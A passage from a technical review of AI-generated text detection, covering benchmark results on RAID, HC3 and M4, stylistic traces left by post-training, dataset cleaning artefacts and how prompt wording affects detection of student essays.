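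A trained detector can also learn the artefact that a repetition penalty leaves, but it then generalises poorly to other text. RoBERTa detectors trained on penalised text averaged 96% accuracy on penalised text and 57% on text from nucleus sampling. Those trained on nucleus sampling averaged 65% on penalised text. RAID's drops in recall therefore reflect both the loss of a familiar trace and the addition of an unfamiliar one, and recall alone cannot separate the two effects.

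This weakness matters more when people run open models on their own computers than when a student copies an answer from a hosted assistant. Hollows found a repetition penalty in fifteen programs for running language models, and one of them, Ollama, switches it on by default at 1.1. But *LZ Penalty* (2025) notes that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need one, even under greedy decoding.

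### When the detectors know the benchmark

The twelve detectors had not been trained on RAID. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which teams could train their detectors on it. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The hidden test set had 1,600 additional human documents, 200 per domain, and their AI counterparts. The organisers deliberately included no new generators, domains or decoding settings.

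The best detector, from a team at Leidos, reached 99.4% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. It was a smaller version of RoBERTa, trained with extra weighting to offset the shortage of human texts. Pangram, which sells a detector, reached 99.3%. It started with a detector trained on many other sources, then added to the training data the RAID examples on which that detector made its largest errors. Binoculars scored 79.0%.

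The winning detectors must have been able to detect text generated with a repetition penalty. Such text accounts for 12 of the 34 AI texts per human document, so a detector that missed all of it could not have exceeded 65%. The Leidos detector scored 99.4% overall, so it missed at most about 1.7% of the penalised text. Access to RAID did not guarantee a high score, however. *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a system that was fine-tuned on about a tenth of the data and reached 82.6%.

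These results show that one detector can cover eleven generators, eight domains and four decoding settings at once. A detector that had learned separate clues for each combination would score just as well, so the results do not show that this one has learned what AI text has in common. Dugan and colleagues similarly warn that success in this setting does not imply generalisation to unseen models.

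They also found clues that have little to do with who wrote the text. The generated recipes had numbered steps and the human ones did not. The human abstracts had regular line breaks, which the generated ones lacked. One weak entry in the contest may well have relied on formatting, since it caught 98.8% of AI recipes and 83.1% of AI abstracts but less than 8% of AI text in five of the other six domains.

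To see how much these clues helped, Dugan and colleagues removed the worst of them by hand and trained a RoBERTa detector on the data before and after. Its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67, so the removed clues explain only a small part of its success, though subtler ones may have remained.

Better evidence for a general signal comes from Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of an unmodified BERT network, using RAID texts from all but one family of generators. Accuracy on the omitted family ranged from 88.6% for Cohere to 99.7% for Llama. Neither of the two formatting clues can explain these results, because recipes were not among the domains and BERT's tokeniser discards line breaks. Some signal does carry over between generators, although the omitted family was given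 the same prompts as the others and the human texts came from the same sources.

Changing those sources can hurt detection more than changing the generator. The detector that Dubois and colleagues trained on a mixture of decoding settings learned from RAID's human texts and did much worse on news articles from a new source. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, found the same weakness with other benchmarks. They trained a RoBERTa detector on MAGE, which covers ten domains and 27 generators. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall was 80% on MAGE and 53%, 24% and 4% on three other benchmarks. Training on several benchmarks together helped but left a large gap. When they held out one domain at a time within MAGE, many of the errors were human texts that the detector confidently labelled AI.

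RAID is still in use, and *MELD* (2026) reports the top result among open-source entries on RAID's public leaderboard. The leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately, which helps readers interpret the scores. But Dugan and colleagues expected developers to specialise eventually in the conditions the benchmark covers, even without training on its texts.

It may also require more than one kind of coverage. Blicharz and Grunwald identified the few dozen activations that best revealed each generator's text. Base and chat models had at most 5% of their combined set of these activations in common in any pairing, compared with 8 to 24% for pairs of chat models. Chat models apparently share traces that base models lack, and changing the decoding rule is unlikely to remove all of them.

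## Telling chat models apart: the style left by post-training

Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. Companies use different examples and raters, so their models may end up with different styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how different the models are by training classifiers to identify which model wrote a text.

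### Naming the model

"Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models" collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. It fine-tuned a pretrained network on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. The network identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The experiment included no human text, so the classifier is not an AI-text detector. This makes the result easier to interpret, because it cannot depend on how human text was collected or formatted. All five models also had the same prompts, so the classifier could not use topic to tell them apart.

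Sun and colleagues then repeated the test with small Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. Accuracy was 96.3% for the post-trained versions and 87.3% for the base versions, compared with 25% for guessing. The base models continued web pages instead of answering requests, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But base models clearly have recognisable habits, so post-training is not the only source of a model's style.

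Post-training seems to matter more than size for telling models apart. A classifier could distinguish the base and post-trained versions of one Qwen model 96.8% of the time, but the best result for two post-trained Qwen models of different sizes was 85.5%.

Length and formatting explain little of this. Accuracy was still 93.0% when the researchers asked the four small post-trained models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. The classifiers also worked on new prompts, scoring between 88% and 99% when trained on one of four prompt collections and tested on the other three.

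### What survives rewriting

Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set to find out which features of the texts make up the style.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat services | Four post-trained open models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or markdown | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
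| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar but lowers accuracy on the chat services by only about 6 points more than removing punctuation alone, so much of the style is in the choice of words. Some of these words are characteristic openings and transitions. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and" and "of" less than the others. Using only the first token of an answer gave about 50% accuracy.

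Paraphrasing and translation replace most of those words, yet accuracy stayed above 90% for the post-trained models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in content, for example in how much detail they give. That is plausible, but paraphrasing also preserves the length of an answer and the order of its points, which have little to do with meaning.

These results show that the rewritten text still contains information about which model wrote the original. But each classifier was trained on thousands of examples altered in the same way, so the results don't establish that a detector trained on ordinary answers would recognise a paraphrased one.

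### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training gives each answer a reward, which is an estimate of how much raters would like it. The model then learns to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a constant β times the average of log(new probability/old probability). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible solution:

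new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. This means that reward − β · log(new/old) must be equal for all answers, and rearranging that condition gives the formula.

Suppose two wordings start out equally likely, one gets 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The higher-reward wording becomes exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the split goes from 50–50 to 88–12.

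A reward gap of 0.2 is a mild preference. In the standard model of such comparisons, a rater picks the answer whose reward is higher by d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 55% for d = 0.2. So a wording that wins 55% of comparisons can end up in 88% of the answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

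Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for mild preferences of this kind. They had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the post-trained one. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real continuations.

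They then prepared 30 pairs of AI-written abstracts on the same topics and of similar length. One abstract in each pair had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

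With β at 0.1, a 52.4% preference would shift an even split to about 72–28. This is only a rough estimate, because real training may not reach the optimum and the abstracts differed in many words at once.

"Nuanced" fits the explanation badly. By the same arithmetic, about 61% of raters would have to favour the word to explain a rise of this size, but when one abstract in a pair contained it, raters chose the abstract with more overused words only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have noticed the word and disliked it. Its overuse may instead have come from supervised fine-tuning, which their comparison of the two Llama models cannot separate from preference training.

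Raters may also have a more general preference for typical wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher score for overall helpfulness to the answer that was more probable under a base model. Correctness is only one part of quality, so this tendency may partly reflect a reasonable preference for clear prose.

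Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true quality plus α times the log of the base model's probability, and they estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers that started with probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on single tokens, so a post-trained model behaves somewhat as if its temperature had already been lowered.

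This might explain why the decoding method leaves so little trace in chat models' text. Sun and colleagues generated answers from a post-trained Llama model with greedy decoding, ordinary sampling, top-k and nucleus sampling, then trained classifiers to distinguish the methods two at a time. The best accuracy was 59.6%, barely above guessing. With GPT-2, the sampling method alone could determine whether a detector worked.

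### Goblins and lighthouses

Outsiders rarely learn which training reward produced a given habit, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those mentions. OpenAI found that the reward used to train that personality tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets.

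The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI's explanation is that training does not confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded, and that the company reused some of the model's outputs in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and kept mentioning goblins.

Supervised fine-tuning can pass on a style without a reward signal. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time.

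Sometimes a model's stylistic habit comes from a specific set of documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), answers lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning in some model lines and during preference training in others. Some models produce more varied answers than people do.

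### Repetition across documents

These habits repeat across texts, whereas GPT-2's loops repeat a phrase within one text, where any reader can see it. A habit may appear only once per text, so it becomes obvious only when someone compares hundreds of texts. A repetition penalty can stop a model from writing "tapestry" twice in an essay, but it counts only the tokens in the current context, so the model can still use the word once in every essay.

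In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models passages of about 500 words of human writing, from genres ranging from podcasts to academic papers, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They compared the results with what the human author wrote next. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts.

GPT-4o also differed from human writers in grammar. It used present participial clauses, as in "she left the room, closing the door behind her", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. Llama's base models stayed near the human rates, while the post-trained versions departed from them in much the same direction as GPT-4o. The prompt is unlikely to have caused these differences, because all the models had a sample of the style they were supposed to match.

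Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers on 66 such features to separate human text from the text of one model. The classifiers were typically 93 to 98% accurate when trained on one of the study's two collections and tested on the other. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. Classifiers trained on text from post-trained models still did better than chance on these abstracts, while those trained on text from Llama's base models scored 50%. Post-trained models therefore seem to share some grammar, but a detector that relied on it would have trouble with an unfamiliar genre.

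A detector that relies on this style could also flag people who only used a model to correct their own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves. Even when the models made minimal edits to a human text, they removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns.

Sentence patterns recur too. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences common across a collection. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" becomes article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Many other phrases fit the same template. On average, 95% of the film-review summaries by language models contained at least one common template of six words, compared with 38% of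 the human texts. For the model OLMo, the figure stayed between 95% and 98% under every sampling setting they tried.

The difference between human and AI texts depends on the genre. In summaries of medical evidence, which are formulaic, 83% of the human texts contained a template, compared with 88% of the AI texts.

Shaib and colleagues found that 75% of OLMo's templates were among the most common sequences in a sample of its published pretraining text, compared with 34% of other sequences. The model had learned the templates by its first saved checkpoint, which suggests that post-training did not create them. Post-training could still play a large role. The preference formula only multiplies probabilities that already exist, but that can turn a common phrase into a constant one.

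### What this means for detectors

If post-training gives chat models a common style, a detector trained only on base models should miss it. Pu and colleagues found something close to this in 2023. Their detectors, when trained on a medium-sized model, usually also worked on a larger one in the same family. They suggest that the smaller model produces similar artefacts but a wider range of them, so training on its text covers most of the larger model's artefacts.

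However, the detector trained without GPT-3 or GPT-4, which did worse than chance on GPT-4's news text, also reached only about 63% accuracy on film reviews by either model. Pu and colleagues note that both models come from the same company. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were also the only two of the thirteen models with post-training, since OpenAI had tuned this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Post-training is therefore a likely reason for the failure, though the two were probably also the largest models in the set.

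Training a detector on chat models does not ensure that it will recognise newer ones, because their styles keep changing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing firm Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. A "tell" in this study is a word, phrase or pattern that a model uses far more than people do. About 65% of the tells were specific to one model family. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, shared only 45% of their tells. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

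Well-known tells are becoming less common, perhaps because developers have read the complaints about them. Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, so when the choice is between Astra and a human, an em dash is weak evidence of a human author. But Astra has slightly more tells overall than Sol, and its word frequencies differ slightly more from those of human writers.

*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested detectors on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Binoculars failed on the newer models. Trained detectors did well on the models they were trained on, but transferred better in one direction between generations than in the other. Some detectors with a high AUROC caught almost no AI text once the threshold was strict enough to avoid flagging human writers. Focusing training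 and calibration on the most extreme scores reduced the false-positive rate from about 1% to 0.25%, with recall still at 90%. The thesis recommends continually recalibrating detectors as new models appear.

Another approach is to look for the effect of post-training itself instead of any particular word. The preference formula can be rearranged as

log(new probability) − log(old probability) = reward/β − log Z.

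The gap between a text's log-probability under a post-trained model and under its base model indicates how strongly post-training favours that text. IRM, a zero-shot detector, uses this gap. But the post-trained model was trained to answer requests, and a detector normally receives an answer without the request.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, put back a generic version of the missing context. Their detector, EchoPrompt, places a fixed introduction before every text, which tells the model that it is an AI assistant and that what follows is content it generated in response to a user's request. The score is the average over the tokens of

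log p_post-trained(token | introduction, earlier tokens) − log p_base(token | earlier tokens),

and a high score means AI.

Bao and colleagues tested EchoPrompt on three benchmarks, including RAID, using a pair of Llama 3 models for scoring. EchoPrompt's average AUROC was 0.956, compared with 0.949 for IRM and 0.901 for Binoculars. The advantage over IRM was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where EchoPrompt's recall was 82% and IRM's was 73%.

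Leaving the introduction empty lowered the AUROC by about 5 points with one pair of scoring models and by more than 12 with another. Within the introduction, the clause about a user's request helped most, as one would expect if the signal comes from the link between a request and its answer. Telling the model that it is an assistant helped only a little.

To test whether the detector flags anything that reads like an answer, Bao and colleagues ran it on the paired human and ChatGPT answers in HC3. It separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.987, but they had used other texts from HC3 to choose the introduction, so the test is not fully independent.

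EchoPrompt's AUROC fell to 0.825 on a group of RAID's generators made up mostly of models that continue text. This fits the idea that EchoPrompt detects a trace of post-training. But the three benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the newer models that Binoculars missed.

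## HC3 and M4: domain-specific prompts and cleaned training text

Detectors learn the style of chat models from examples, many of which came from two 2023 corpora, HC3 and M4. Because AI text contains generation artefacts, both corpora used prompts adapted to each domain and were cleaned to remove the most obvious artefacts. Some remained, and later audits found that detectors had learned them.

### Two answers to each question

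In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe building HC3 from questions that people had already answered. The English part has 24,322 questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. About 70% of the questions come from ELI5, a dataset collected from Reddit. The rest cover finance, medicine, computing and general knowledge.

ChatGPT had no developer interface yet, so the researchers entered the questions on its website using automation tools. They started a new conversation for each question because earlier messages can influence an answer. They added "Explain like I'm five" to the Reddit questions, since the human answers had been written for that request. They used no special prompts beyond such additions, and they warn that asking ChatGPT to pretend to be Shakespeare could produce text that gets past their detectors. ChatGPT's answers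 averaged 198 words and the human ones 143. On general-knowledge questions, ChatGPT averaged 132 words and humans 35.

Guo and colleagues listed phrases that revealed whether ChatGPT or a person had written an answer, including "AI assistant" and "I'm sorry to hear that" for ChatGPT, and "Hmm", "Nope" and "My view is" for people. They then deleted every sentence that contained one of these phrases from both the human and AI answers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the raw answers, on the filtered answers, and on single sentences from each. The table shows the F1 scores, out of 100.

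| Training text | Raw answers | Filtered answers | Raw sentences | Filtered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 99.8 | 99.7 | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Filtered answers | 99.8 | 99.8 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| Raw sentences | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Filtered sentences | 97.0 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 98.4 |

For whole answers, the filter made almost no difference, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the filtered phrases do not affect the RoBERTa detector. The detector clearly works without them, but ChatGPT's answers were also longer and more formal than the human ones, and deleting a few sentences leaves most of that difference in place.

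Filtering helped a detector trained on whole answers to classify single sentences, possibly because without the telltale phrases it had to rely on evidence spread through the whole answer. But the last row of the table shows that a detector trained on filtered sentences did worse on raw answers, the kind people submit when they paste in unedited text, than on filtered ones. It scored 99.1 on filtered answers and 97.0 on raw ones, which still contained phrases missing from its training data.

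All these tests used HC3's own questions, generator and prompts, so they are weak evidence of how detectors perform on other text. Baidya and colleagues' DeBERTa detector did poorly when they moved it from HC3 to another model's answers, and the public HC3 detector later failed on student essays.

### Several prompts per domain

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) aimed for more variety in *M4*. Its English texts cover five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers, arXiv abstracts and peer reviews. The generators are ChatGPT, GPT-4, davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), Cohere, Dolly-v2 and BLOOMz (an open multilingual model). M4 also has texts in six other languages.

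Each domain has its own prompts, and there are four for peer reviews. One gives the paper's title and only the instruction "Please write a peer review for the paper". Another asks the model to begin by "describing what problem or question this paper addresses, then strengths and weaknesses". The other two repeat these requests and add the abstract. Some Reddit prompts ask for an answer "like I am five years old" and others for one "in an expert confident voice". Wang and colleagues wanted the outputs to vary as they would in real use.

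The paper describes two to eight prompts for each combination of English domain and generator, but its own count shows only one for 14 of the 25. ChatGPT had five prompts each for Reddit and arXiv, but only one each for Wikipedia and WikiHow. Every text in another language came from a single prompt.

Every English text had to be at least 1,000 characters long, because OpenAI's detector at the time was unreliable on shorter ones. The researchers also set a minimum output length for some models, and noticed that some of them reached it by repeating themselves. A constraint meant to make AI text more like human text can therefore add an artefact.

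Wang and colleagues cleaned the text because extra newlines and bullet points could help a detector succeed without learning more general signals. For quality control, they read only 10 to 20 texts per domain and generator, looking for models that failed completely, for example by repeating themselves or answering in the wrong language. They checked individual texts only for length, because selecting them by hand could have introduced bias.

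*M4GT-Bench* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), the successor to M4, added student essays and about 51,000 more human texts. A "minimal cleaning" of these added human texts removed stray commas and repeated newlines from WikiHow; reference numbers, web addresses and very short paragraphs from Wikipedia; and line breaks from arXiv abstracts. Most of these came from web crawling and PDF conversion, so removing them was meant to restore what the human authors had written.

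Between them, the two projects used four kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | Widen the range of AI text | Four ways of requesting a peer review |
| Length and format constraints | Make AI text comparable to human text | The 1,000-character minimum |
| Filters | Delete known giveaways | Removing sentences with "AI assistant" |
| Rejection rules | Drop refusals and failed output | Excluding a model that answers in the wrong language |

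### From one domain to another

Wang and colleagues measured how well detectors transfer by training them on one domain of M4 and testing them on all five. These are RoBERTa's accuracies with ChatGPT as the generator.

| Training domain | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 99.7% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 55.6% | 60.7% |
| WikiHow | 18.3% | 99.7% | 89.3% | 96.9% | 84.4% |
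| Reddit | 79.1% | 82.4% | 89.7% | 99.5% | 80.6% |
| arXiv | 91.5% | 75.7% | 95.9% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Peer reviews | 58.2% | 66.0% | 75.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

The detector trained on WikiHow did far worse than guessing on Wikipedia. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 71% of the human articles and 8% of ChatGPT's as machine-written. The patterns it had learned to associate with ChatGPT on WikiHow were therefore more common in the human articles on Wikipedia.

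The results allow a rough check on whether varied prompts help. Average accuracy on the other four domains was 85% after training on Reddit and 79% after training on arXiv, which each had five ChatGPT prompts. It was 75% for peer reviews, which had four prompts, and 72% and 53% for WikiHow and Wikipedia, which had one each. For davinci-003, arXiv had only one prompt, and average accuracy after training on it was 48%.

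That looks encouraging, but detectors trained on peer reviews, which also had four prompts for davinci-003, averaged only 52% on the other domains. The domains also differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from arXiv and peer reviews to the distinctive style of academic writing. Transfer also depends on the network. ELECTRA, which was pretrained to spot replaced words, averaged 95% on the other domains after training on the single-prompt Wikipedia text. Nobody varied the number of prompts in M4 while holding everything else fixed, so the benefit of using more prompts remains unproven.

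### New generators and the trouble with BLOOMz

Wang and colleagues also kept the domain fixed and changed the generator. On arXiv, a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's abstracts was over 99% accurate on those by davinci-003 and Cohere. On BLOOMz, it was 78% accurate and caught only 55% of the AI abstracts. Most of the other detectors also had trouble with BLOOMz, although RoBERTa did well on BLOOMz's Wikipedia articles. GPTZero, used without further training, caught 87% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles and 2% of BLOOMz's.

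The good results on arXiv may be partly due to double spaces in M4's human abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found the same double spaces in the 2024 contest, which built on M4. A detector that looks for them will work on any generator that doesn't produce them. A simpler classifier, based on how highly a language model ranks each word, fell from 96% on ChatGPT's abstracts to 65% on davinci-003's.

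M4 used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a decision, to check for this kind of problem. It concluded that the detectors relied on word choice and had not overfitted to artefacts. But because LIME scores words, it would probably miss a double space.

Wang and colleagues suspect that BLOOMz's output is unusual because the model was fine-tuned mainly on standard language-processing tasks. Decoding may also have contributed in its arXiv abstracts, since they are the only texts in M4 whose listed settings include a repetition penalty.

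Among the generators that classifiers were trained to name in M4GT-Bench, BLOOMz was the easiest for every classifier to identify. Human annotators noticed that its texts were more likely to end in strings of numbers or a repeated "YES" or "NO". M4's quality control evidently let some failed output through.

Wang and colleagues used M4GT-Bench to test detectors on text from unseen generators, across all domains at once. A RoBERTa detector trained on every generator was 99.3% accurate. The next table shows the results of leaving one generator out of the training data and testing on that generator's text. The false-positive rates are estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

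| Unseen generator | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.9% | 34% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 41% | 79.4% |
| davinci-003 | 98.5% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Cohere | 98.5% | 42% | 78.2% |
| Dolly-v2 | 97.5% | 42% | 77.8% |
| BLOOMz | 60.2% | 40% | 60.3% |

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as poor generalisation to unseen generators, which is partly right for BLOOMz. For the other five generators, the detector caught nearly all the AI texts, and accuracy fell because it flagged more than a third of the human texts, which are the same whichever generator is tested.

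The cleaning may be responsible. The human texts in these tests came from the added set, which the researchers had cleaned, while the training data contained other human texts. If those still had stray line breaks, the detector could have learned to treat text without them as AI-generated. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also account for the high accuracy when they mixed all the texts and split them at random.

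### Rules that create new differences

A cleaning rule that applies to only one class, or affects one class more, can create a new difference between the classes for the detector to learn. *HACo-Det* (2025), which concerns texts with both human and AI authors, describes a rule that discards any generated text shorter than the human original. This removes answers that stop too early. Used alone, the rule also leaves every AI text at least as long as its original, so the detector can use length as a clue.

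The same project screened its human texts and excluded Wikipedia pages with lists, papers full of formulas, and sports reports with too many names. These exclusions make the data tidier, but people may well submit such texts to a detector.

Setting a minimum length does not make human and AI texts match in length either. In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) report that M4's human texts averaged 3,162 characters and its AI texts 1,588. The medians were closer, at 1,697 and 1,454. In HC3, where ChatGPT's answers had no required length, the median was 1,012 characters for AI answers and 422 for human ones.

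The obvious precaution is to treat human and AI texts alike. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a framework and benchmark for Hindi, applies the same preprocessing to both classes, and the same checks for language, length, duplicates and malformed samples. Identical rules can still affect the classes differently. For example, a minimum length will remove more texts from whichever class has more short ones.

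### Auditing the data

Gritsai and colleagues tried to measure the quality of 18 datasets and subsets, including HC3 and M4. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.8 on HC3 and 98.7 on M4. They suspected that such high scores reflect easy data, so they looked for other differences between the human and AI-generated texts.

In one test, they gave each word a 70% chance of being replaced with a synonym and measured how far each text's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) moved. They then took the logarithm of the ratio between the average movements of the human and AI texts, so a score of 0 means that both classes moved equally. HC3 scored 0.264, M4 0.107 and the best dataset 0.024. Other tests shuffled sentences or measured the geometric complexity of the embeddings.

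Gritsai and colleagues conclude that every dataset fails at least one of their tests. However, the tests have no fixed pass mark, and a real difference in how people and models write would also produce a bad score. A dataset whose human and model texts were indistinguishable would score best.

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched for artefacts in DetectRL, a benchmark with 56,000 AI texts from four models. They read a sample, then wrote search patterns for what they had found: stock openings, refusals, repeated parts of the prompt, and labels such as "[assistant]". The patterns matched 20,325 texts, including 98.5% of those from Claude. Most of Claude's texts began with "Here is" or something similar.

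They trained RoBERTa on the Claude data, where it was 99.9% accurate. When they began 560 human texts with a typical chatbot line introducing a seven-sentence abstract, the detector labelled 492 of them as AI. After training on cleaned data, it labelled only 16 as AI.

To clean the data, Dingfelder and Riess removed refusals altogether and deleted sentences that matched the other patterns. They ran a detector trained on the uncleaned data over the result to find what they had missed, and compared each text's length with that of its human counterpart to find where they had deleted too much. They had GPT-4.1 mini repair the problem cases, with instructions to remove only the contamination. They could not read all the texts, and they expect some artefacts to remain. The search patterns are also specific to these four models, so a model with a different stock opening would need new patterns.

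Cleaning the training text did not help the detector generalise. Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on Claude's original arXiv abstracts and another on the cleaned ones, then tested both on other domains and models. On cleaned test data, the detector trained on the original abstracts had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.854 for the one trained on cleaned abstracts. The stock openings had made the detector easy to fool, but apparently had not stopped it from learning other features.

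Cleaning M4's formatting did improve generalisation. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa on arXiv abstracts from M4 and from two contests that built on it. F1, averaged over both classes, was at least 99.5 on abstracts from the same source. It was 33.3 on four other collections in which the two classes were formatted alike, the same score as giving every text one label. When they standardised the spacing, quotation marks and dashes of both classes before training, the average on those four collections rose to 65.2. Scores on the original abstracts fell by about 22 points, which suggests how much the formatting had contributed.

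DeBERTa could not use this shortcut because its tokenizer discards line breaks and extra spaces. It scored 68.7 on M4's abstracts, where RoBERTa scored 99.6. A ranking of detectors on this data would partly reflect differences between their tokenizers.

In the later of the two contests, held in 2025, the formatting differences had been only partly removed and could still help a detector tell human abstracts from AI ones. The gap in double spaces had disappeared, but 91% of the human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of the AI ones.

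Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend that anyone releasing a dataset also publish the score of a simple classifier that uses only surface features. Across ten collections, this score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how often a formatting change made the public HC3 detector reverse a correct "AI" label. It did not predict how much accuracy detectors trained on a collection would lose on other data (correlation −0.16). Ten collections are too few to rule out a link, but a dataset on which formatting changes often fool a detector is not necessarily the worst one to train on.

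## Student essays: one added instruction changes the detection score

Researchers chose the prompts for HC3 and M4, but a student who gets an essay from a chatbot writes the prompt, and may ask for good grammar or a clear position without thinking about detectors. In *How You Prompt Matters!*, Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) tested whether adding one such requirement affects detection. The models and detectors they used are now old, but the experiment is easy to interpret because they changed the prompt one sentence at a time.

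### Eleven ordinary requirements

Koike and colleagues started with 500 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and the questions the students had answered. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer the same questions. Their plain instruction gave the question and asked for an essay with as many words as the student's.

Eleven other versions each added one requirement, based on a list of qualities from research on automated essay scoring. One was "Your essay must be logically organized." The others asked for correct grammar, correct spelling, professional-level vocabulary, varied words and sentence structures, relevance, concrete evidence, connected paragraphs, effective transitions, a clear position, and persuasiveness. This gave twelve test sets per model, each with 500 AI essays and the same 500 human ones.

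They ran three detectors on every set. The first was the public HC3 detector, a RoBERTa network trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. The second, ArguGPT, is a larger RoBERTa trained on argumentative essays, and the AI essays in its training data were all generated from instructions that followed one pattern. The third was ChatGPT, which was given five human essays and five of its own before classifying each new one.

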